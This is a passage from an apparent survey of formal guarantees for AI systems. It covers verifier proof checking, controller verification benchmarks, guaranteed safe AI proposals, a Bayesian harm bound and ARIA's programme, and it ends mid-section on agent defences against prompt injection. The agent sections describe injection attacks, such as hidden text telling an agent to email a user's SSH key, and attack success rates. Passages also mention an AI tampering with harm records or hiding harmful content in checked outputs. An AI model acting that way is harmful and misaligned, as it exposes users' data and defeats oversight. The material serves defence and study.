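*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how checking a verifier's proof catches numerical errors. If rounding has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails for that case and the user gets a warning. Sometimes the check fails because the written proof is flawed even though the property is true, so a slower solver with sound arithmetic can try the case again.

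The checker then has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. It is somewhat slower, although users can choose to accept parts of a proof unchecked. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a later version with formal proofs about the checker and the mathematics it relies on, including Farkas' lemma. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually but do not yet.

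A certificate of this kind protects against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding errors, because the theorem it confirms is still about a network that computes with exact real numbers.

### Questions with known answers

Developers can also test verifiers on questions whose answers they already know. Many ordinary benchmarks are poor tests of soundness. The competition's benchmark for image transformers, for instance, leaves out most questions for which an attack finds a counterexample, so a program that declared every property true would look almost perfect on it.

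*SoundnessBench* (2024) includes 26 networks trained to contain counterexamples that standard attacks miss, which provide 206 properties known to be false. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Another benchmark uses 50 logical formulas that can be true and 50 that cannot. It turns them into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does.

These tests take fewer resources than certificates, but they cover only fairly small networks. Passing them all gives only an empirical estimate of the verifier's reliability, and a new attack that finds the hidden counterexamples would make the tests too easy.

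### What better engineering can fix

Bugs in verifiers and the variation caused by batch size are both engineering defects. Checking certificates can expose a false proof, and a fixed order of addition removes the variation but slows the computation. For a small network on a fixed setup, engineers can also account for rounding in the proof.

Machines that round differently can give different results on a borderline input, and engineering cannot eliminate this. A guarantee therefore has to specify the setup it covers or rest on a proof that the margin is larger than any rounding error on the machines in question. It also depends on the physical machine matching its description, because a proof about a program does not rule out a faulty chip or a corrupted weights file.

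## Proofs about physical systems, and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A certificate for an image classifier covers one answer at a time. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so a proof about its behaviour has to include the equations of the physical system it controls. Where engineers know those equations, verifiers can prove what the network and the system will do together. Some researchers want to extend such proofs to AI in general, which would require a mathematical description of everything relevant that an AI can affect.

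### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

Suppose a network controls the water level x of a tank that overflows at 2 metres. It changes the level at this rate, in metres per minute:

u(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 1)

The network fills the tank at a steady rate up to 1 metre, fills it more slowly from 1 to 1.5 metres, and drains it above 1.5 metres. Rain and leaks change the level by up to 0.2 metres per minute in either direction. The level starts between 0 and 1 metre, and we want to prove that the tank never overflows.

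One method is to compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at a given time. If the network updates the flow every half minute, the levels spread out like this:

| Minutes | True range of levels | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 1.35 | 0.15 to 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 to 1.53 | 0.13 to 1.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 to 1.61 | −0.08 to 2.05 |

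The true upper limit approaches 1.7 but never passes it, so the tank is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a false alarm after three steps because it doesn't account for a nearly full tank filling more slowly, and the error from each step carries into the next. Real systems have several variables, and their exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes and try to keep this error small.

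A barrier certificate avoids computing the steps. It is a function B of the system's state that is negative at every allowed starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero. A system that starts where B is negative can never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise through zero on the way.

For the tank, B(x) = x − 1.8 works if the network adjusts the flow continuously. B is negative for levels from 0 to 1 and positive from 2 upwards. At 1.8 metres, where B is zero, the network drains 0.3 metres per minute and rain adds at most 0.2, so the level falls. This check covers all future time, whereas a reachable set covers only the computed period. With more variables, the points where B is zero form a surface, and a verifier has to check all of it. Finding a suitable B is also harder, and researchers often train a second network to serve as B.

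Both proofs assume that the rain stays within the limit. If a storm adds 0.6 metres per minute, the level rises towards 2.1 metres and the tank overflows.

### Small controllers in the ARCH competition

A yearly competition called ARCH-COMP compares programs that produce such proofs. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four of them (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The organisers do not rank the tools, and not every tool attempted every benchmark. Six of the benchmarks show the range of results:

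| System | State variables | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with cruise control | 6 | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, in at most 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | Rises to a set height and stays there, over 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Aeroplane | 12 | Stays within limits on sideways drift and tilt for 2 seconds | Three tools refuted it |
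| Robot | 4 | Avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 seconds | Two tools proved it for an ordinary controller, four for a robustly trained one |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Keeps the pole upright from second 8 to second 10 | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | Obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds | Unsolved |

The networks are small even compared with those in the verifiers' competition. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between the network and the machine. For the cart, the controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can build up over hundreds of steps. CORA succeeded only when each starting variable was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting region.

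Simulations of the spacecraft look stable, but CORA's reachable sets grow until they are useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the distance to the target. The margin is also thin, since at the nearest starting corner the spacecraft may begin at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the property only when it halved the range of starting velocities.

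As with image classifiers, training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

One benchmark includes the aircraft's motion, which the ACAS Xu proofs left out. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending, and the property to prove is that they stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The network's advice permits several accelerations. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer, the property holds at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second but fails at 22.5. If the pilot always picks the middle one, it holds at 22.5 but fails at 25.5. The specification allows the pilot any permitted choice at each step, but the tools checked only these two fixed strategies.

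The result can also depend on how often the controller is assumed to act. Three tools proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into the required range when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously, and the same network fails under that assumption.

The models are simplified. The benchmark's aeroplane model sets both mass and gravity to 1 and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the control forces. Even if the tools had proved the property, the result would not have applied to a real aircraft.

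### From controllers to AI in general

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using proofs for much more than controllers. In their plan, secure hardware would check a proof before a machine did anything dangerous. A DNA synthesiser would not make any sequence that lacked a proof of safety, and a drone would not take off without one. An untrusted AI could write these proofs, because a small program can check them. One existing checker, for the Metamath proof language, has about 300 lines.

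Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that safety requires proof starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find that way.

The reasoning is valid for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But the theorem concerns only whether a proof exists, and every proof that a machine is safe may be too long to write down. The axioms for a physical system are also usually incomplete, so a safe system may have no proof of safety because the axioms don't rule out something that can't happen.

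Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the powerful verified systems people use would not be neural networks. A network would discover how to do a task, and AI tools would then convert its method into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because networks are special for how well they learn, not how they run afterwards. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The evidence so far favours Hatfield-Dodds, as nobody has turned the abilities of a large language model into code that a person can follow or a verifier can check.

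A broader proposal came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model

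In the tank example, the equation is the world model, "never above 2 metres" is the specification, and the check at 1.8 metres serves as the verifier. By contrast, a proof of local robustness has no world model, because it concerns only a network's inputs and outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for the world model, 0 to 7 for the specification and 0 to 10 for the verifier. These are some of the levels:

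| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 4: formal logic with learned definitions of some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
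| Verifier | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 9 for the verifier includes both deterministic and probabilistic guarantees, since the proved limit can be zero. The definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than its name suggests, because it also includes methods that only approach a correct answer as computing power grows. If such a method stops after a finite time, its result is an estimate. However, Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

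They also show how doubts about the world model weaken a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely reliable model, and ε usually has to be estimated from experience.

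### Whether the model matches the world

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in 2024, using the Mars landing of the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed.

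Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann, the model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, the proof about the tank needs only an upper limit on the rain.

This answers the demand for exactness, but someone still has to justify the limit. Mathematics can show that a simple model covers every behaviour of a more detailed one, but we have to rely on measurement and experience to judge whether the detailed model covers everything that happens in reality. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them openly so that others can check them. That is an advantage, but the guarantee is still only as reliable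 as the evidence for the assumptions.

The two sides are far apart on DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since much of human biology is still unknown. Ammann proposes a narrower test for viruses. A model would check whether any protein the virus encodes can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus into the cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. The test would require modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

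Ammann's version is far more practical, though Ammann admits that it is still beyond current abilities. It also proves less. Proving that a sequence cannot infect human cells by one route is useful, but much weaker than proving that the sequence is safe. For example, a toxin gene placed in a bacterium can harm people without any virus entering a cell.

Dickson also argued that a proof about the physical world would need complete, detailed data about starting conditions. This objection is weaker, because verifiers already work with ranges. The proof about the tank holds for every starting level between 0 and 1 metre, so a rough gauge is enough. For the cart and the spacecraft, however, the tools succeeded only with a narrowed starting range. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, even a narrow range soon spreads too far to be useful. Ammann accepts that the approach suits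 fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grid and supply chain management. Ammann sees no practical way to specify safety formally for open-ended language, so the approach does not suit chatbots.

A backup controller can shorten the period a proof must cover. Suppose an untrusted AI runs the tank, and the pump and the rain together can raise the level by at most 0.7 metres per minute. A monitor checks the level every half minute and switches to a simple draining program whenever it exceeds 1.6 metres. The level can then reach at most 1.95 metres, whatever the AI does, provided that the drain can remove water faster than the rain adds it. This guarantee requires no proof about the AI and no prediction beyond the next half minute. If the monitor also compares its measurements with the model's predictions, it can switch early when the model turns out to be wrong. The method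 requires a safe state to fall back on, which many physical systems have, but there is no such state once an AI has emailed a dangerous recipe.

A capable AI might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. This defence suits problems with a unique answer, but most engineering problems have many acceptable answers. Ammann therefore suggests limiting the AI's choice when proving uniqueness is impractical.

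Dickson's last point is that even with a perfect proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. In response, Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with hardware that reveals tampering. Authentication can confirm that a device holds the right secret key, but not that every transistor works as designed. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems, so critics and supporters largely agree on this point.

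### A limit on the probability of harm

If nobody can write down one correct world model, a program could keep many candidates and act cautiously while it is unsure which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit on risk for this approach. As long as one of the candidates is correct, the highest risk estimate among them is at least as high as the correct one, even if nobody knows which candidate is correct. The program can ignore candidates that fit the evidence very badly, so that absurd theories don't determine the limit.

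The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The updated value is the theory's posterior probability. The program then ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Call the set of theories it keeps K. The main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

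P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over theories i in K of P(harm | theory i)

for every action at every time, provided that α < δ · P(true theory), where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof is short. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α. The true theory then always passes the test for K, because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1. The maximum risk over K is therefore at least as high as the true risk.

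For example, suppose there are four theories, each with a prior of 25%, and we accept a 5% chance of error. Then α must be below 1.25%, so we choose 1%. After some observations, the theories predict these risks for a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

All four theories stay in K, so the limit is 90% and a cautious system would block the action. The ordinary Bayesian average is 3.8%. Raising α to 5% would remove theory D and lower the limit to 20%. Raising it to 10% would leave only A and B, with a limit of 1%. But the theorem does not cover either of those values of α. If D is wrong, further observations should reduce its posterior until it drops out of K, unless it differs from the true theory only in situations that nobody has observed.

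This is a probabilistic guarantee. Unlike in randomised smoothing, the chance of error δ covers the whole run, however many actions the system considers. The risk of the actions themselves still accumulates. If a guardrail allows actions that each have a 10% chance of harm, 25 such actions lead to harm about 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn high rewards, but an explosion ends the game if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, so limiting the chance of error to 5% requires α below about 0.00005. With very small values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With large values, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as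 well as a guardrail based on the ordinary Bayesian average. The results were consistent with the theorem but gave little sign that its limit is useful in practice.

The strongest assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates. The true theory's prior is also unknown, so users have to guess how small α must be. A realistic description of the world would have a tiny prior, so the program would have to keep a huge number of theories, and the limit would be very conservative.

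For realistic problems, nobody can compute the posteriors exactly either. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that more computing power can improve these estimates, and so could make the system safer. But the guardrail would then depend on a network with the usual weaknesses, and he asks how to make sure the agent has not learned to exploit them. The Go experiments suggest this is a serious worry, since a small adversary could reliably find flaws in a much stronger program.

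The theorem could help guard against tampering, in which an AI learns to prevent harm from being recorded instead of preventing the harm itself. As long as the records are accurate, "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" fit the data equally well, so a small enough α keeps both theories in K. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper, before there are any examples to learn from.

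### What happened to the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple led it at first. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

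The programme changed course in November 2025. It had been about to award £18 million, through a competition, to a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but Dalrymple came to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money to open-source tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity.

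Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also gives a political reason. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says that events had disproved the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same AI without one.

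Under the new thesis, large groups of AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent because its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. The existing physical projects, including one on drug supply chains, are continuing.

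None of this shows that guaranteed safe AI is impossible, because ARIA stopped the original plan before anyone had fully tested it. But the programme now concentrates on the area where critics had the fewest objections. Hatfield-Dodds had said that using AI to write verified software was a good idea but could not replace other work on AI safety. The rules of a programming language define what a program does, so a proof about software needs a much simpler world model than a proof about a virus or an economy.

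### When AI writes the proofs

Supporters of formal verification long saw labour as a major obstacle, because experts had needed enormous effort to verify even a small operating system. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of this work, and in 2026 AI did much of the work of verifying two of the most famous proofs in mathematics.

Both projects used Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, followed in October. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens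 of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues add in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work uncovered a problem in a published argument, which they avoided by taking another route.

A reader can trust the result without reading all 43 million lines if they trust the kernel and check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. But "this AI will not harm anyone" is as hard to state exactly as "the model does not deceive its users". In the thesis, Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

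Easier proof-writing therefore helps with some systems more than others. For ordinary software with a clear specification, labour was probably the main obstacle, and the two Lean projects suggest that the labour required is falling fast. For the docking spacecraft, the equations and the speed limit are already exact, so better methods or cleverer proofs might well settle the question. Large neural networks are harder, because the shortest proof about one may be too long for any number of agents to write, and no proof of robustness exists for a network that has adversarial examples. For an AI that deals freely with people, the main obstacle is that nobody has yet written down the statement to prove.

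## Guarantees enforced by software outside the network

In an AI agent, the language model only requests an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. An ordinary program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and waits for the next request. The rule "this agent never emails a confidential file to an outside address" is much closer to a specification than "this agent harms no one", which nobody can define exactly. The model cannot send an email by itself, so the program can refuse to send it.

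Engineers who take this approach treat the model as untrusted, as Moon and Varshney do, and try to guarantee only what the surrounding software will do. Since the 1970s, computer security has relied on such software, called reference monitors, to allow or block each request for access. A rule about who may receive which file is usually simple enough to have an exact monitor in Amer and colleagues' sense.

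### Instructions hidden in data

The main threat to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of several papers, and one of them contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the user's private files to a stranger. The user cannot see this text, but the model reads it just as it reads the user's request.

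Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", took it from SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Engineers fixed that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins, but the model has only been trained to follow these markers, and an attacker can write text that imitates an official instruction.

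An agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which is outside text that has to change what the agent does. An agent summarising a software fault may also write a better summary if it follows a note that the fault depends on another one. Whether such a change is an attack depends on who wrote the text and how far it alters the task, and the text alone does not prove who wrote it.

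### Two theorems about agents

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) presents two theorems, the first about the limits of what training can guarantee and the second about the guarantees that outside software can provide. The first assumes that trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream, and that only the text and the model's computation determine which parts count as commands. It concludes that an attacker can write text that the model has a nonzero probability of treating as a command.

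They argue that the model has to identify real commands from content that the attacker controls. The attacker can imitate whatever features the model has learned to associate with those commands. The same applies to a second language model that screens the text. More training can make the imitation harder, but it does not add a trustworthy record of where each token came from.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because softmax makes the risk under plain sampling greater than zero even when there is no attacker. The theorem applies equally to a model that falls for half of all attacks and one that falls for one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that training can lower the success rate of attacks and that the theorem does not predict that every agent will be compromised.

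Recent models resist simple attacks well. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in the data of simulated applications. All four resisted all 105 attacks in the workplace chat application, even with the security policies switched off. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3%. This bound applies only to standard attacks like these, and Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. A low failure rate also matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 300 emails give a 95% chance of at least one success.

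Bhattarai and Vu's second theorem is about a gate between the model and its tools. The model can only choose from a finite list of action types and fill in their parameters. A fixed rule σ then gives one of two answers:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity and the sources of the data. If the software implements σ correctly, every action has to pass through the gate, and no language model takes part in the decision, then no output of the model can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. This follows because only the gate can start an action, and it starts one only if σ allows it. The rule σ decides by looking up labels and permissions, so persuasive text has no effect on it.

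For example, a PDF might hide an instruction to email the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The key is labeled "confidential", and the policy forbids confidential content in emails unless a separate, recorded step has released it. So even if the model follows the instruction and requests the email, the gate denies the request.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the hard part is making them true. The gate depends on the policy, the labels, the code that reads requests and the code that carries out approved requests. A mistake in any of these can break the guarantee, but all of them are ordinary software, which engineers know how to test and verify much better than they do a language model.

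Zhou and colleagues measured how much such enforcement helps once an attack has fooled the model. They changed their system to replace the user's task with the attacker's text whenever it found an attack in the data. They then ran each model 735 times with the policies off and 735 times with them on.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, policies off | Attacks that succeeded, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
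|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The policies stopped every attack, whichever model was in use, but they also stopped a lot of legitimate work.

### How CaMeL handles one request

In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model that proposes actions also reads the untrusted documents, so an attacker can still steer it towards any action the policy permits. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which removes much of this influence by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted data. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a document and tells it that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the notes from their last meeting.

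1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. To extract the name and the address, it calls a second model that reads the notes but has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted, and so does anything derived from it.
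4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes that tells the agent to forward all the user's emails. The line has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. If the attacker instead replaces Bob's address, the plan runs as written, but the check before sending catches the unfamiliar address. Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, but without the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a swapped address would defeat that version.

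CaMeL does not fully protect the task. If the attacker changes only the document's name, Bob may receive the wrong file, and the check will pass if Bob is allowed to read it.

### Labels that follow the data

Tracking labels this way is called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two labels. One records whether untrusted sources could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both. A single untrusted source makes the combined text untrusted.

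Nobody can tell which parts of a model's input shaped its answer, so the answer has to inherit the labels of everything the model has read. Once an ordinary agent with labels has read one outside email, all its later requests count as untrusted, and the policy blocks any that have serious consequences.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. Some tasks depend on the contents, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. For these, FIDES can have an isolated model read the contents and answer yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email can still change that answer, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions.

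FIDES deliberately does not prevent one kind of leak. If an agent posts in a public channel only when a confidential report contains bad news, the post reveals that the news is bad even if it quotes nothing from the report. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues therefore prove a narrower property, which covers the direct copying of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

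Label tracking is also easy to get wrong. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, which has no formal proof. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved that, unless a program explicitly relabels data, its public outputs reveal nothing about its secret inputs, except possibly through whether the program finishes. The same theorem limits the influence of untrusted data on trusted outputs. It covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. The proof checker Lean has confirmed both the theorem and the correctness of the interpreter that calls the model.

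Zhou and colleagues rely on existing tools instead. Their agents write programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows whether it can affect anything outside itself. If the surrounding software requires a program that returns a whole number, and an attacker gets the model to write one that also deletes files, the type checker rejects it before it runs. To enforce rules about data flow, they use a Haskell library that other researchers had already proved correct.

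### How many tasks the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

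Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. With policies, neither FIDES nor the basic agent carried out any, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed. They report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies. However, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four applications, while FIDES completed 50%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and doubled FIDES's advantage over the basic agent to 16%.

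The perfect security result also depended on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but an engineer protecting a real system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Garby and colleagues ran their own tests of CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning on its policy checks reduced the share of runs it completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another. These figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks. They may also understate the loss relative to an ordinary unprotected agent, since CaMeL still separates planning from reading when its checks are off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished.

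Much of CaMeL's security in these tests came from the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the task's plan would never use. A plan to summarise recent payments, for example, contains no step that sends money. The labels matter in the other 47, where the plan already includes the tool the attacker needs.

Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a good system should lose less than 10% of an agent's task success, and FIDES and CaMeL lose far more. Garby and colleagues came closer with an agent written in LLMbda. With enforcement always on, it completed between 65% and 75% of the banking runs, about as many as CaMeL without its checks. Before reading any real data, the agent's planning model may approve, or "endorse", particular uses of untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues retested two models without endorsement, completion rates were 10 to 13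 percentage points lower.

Endorsement let two attacks succeed in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues report that the same attack also succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation. Labels cannot solve this problem because the user has asked the agent to follow the file's instructions, so the system can either trust the file or refuse the task.

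### What a correct gate still lets through

Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen, from overall safety. An employee who is allowed to send emails can use an agent to send abusive or fraudulent ones, and the gate will allow them. The guarantee also does not cover what the model writes to the user. In an example from Costa and colleagues, hidden text in an email makes the isolated model return an empty summary. No forbidden action takes place, but the user gets a useless answer. A more careful attacker could make the summary misleading instead.

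A policy can also be wrong, and good policies are harder to write for agents. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in a code repository. The agent needs access only to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by that point the agent may already have read untrusted text that could distort any new policy it proposes. Policies are also hard to write for agents that work by clicking and typing, because a rule about mouse clicks can hardly express who may read a file.

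When a policy is unclear about an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users asked to approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If users approve actions automatically, the gate still works as its proof describes, but nearly every action falls under the policy's exception for approved actions.

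The alternative is to limit what an agent can do. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on secure design patterns for agents, which "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". That may be acceptable for an agent that only books meetings, but it makes a general assistant much less useful.

### Policies that allow for uncertainty

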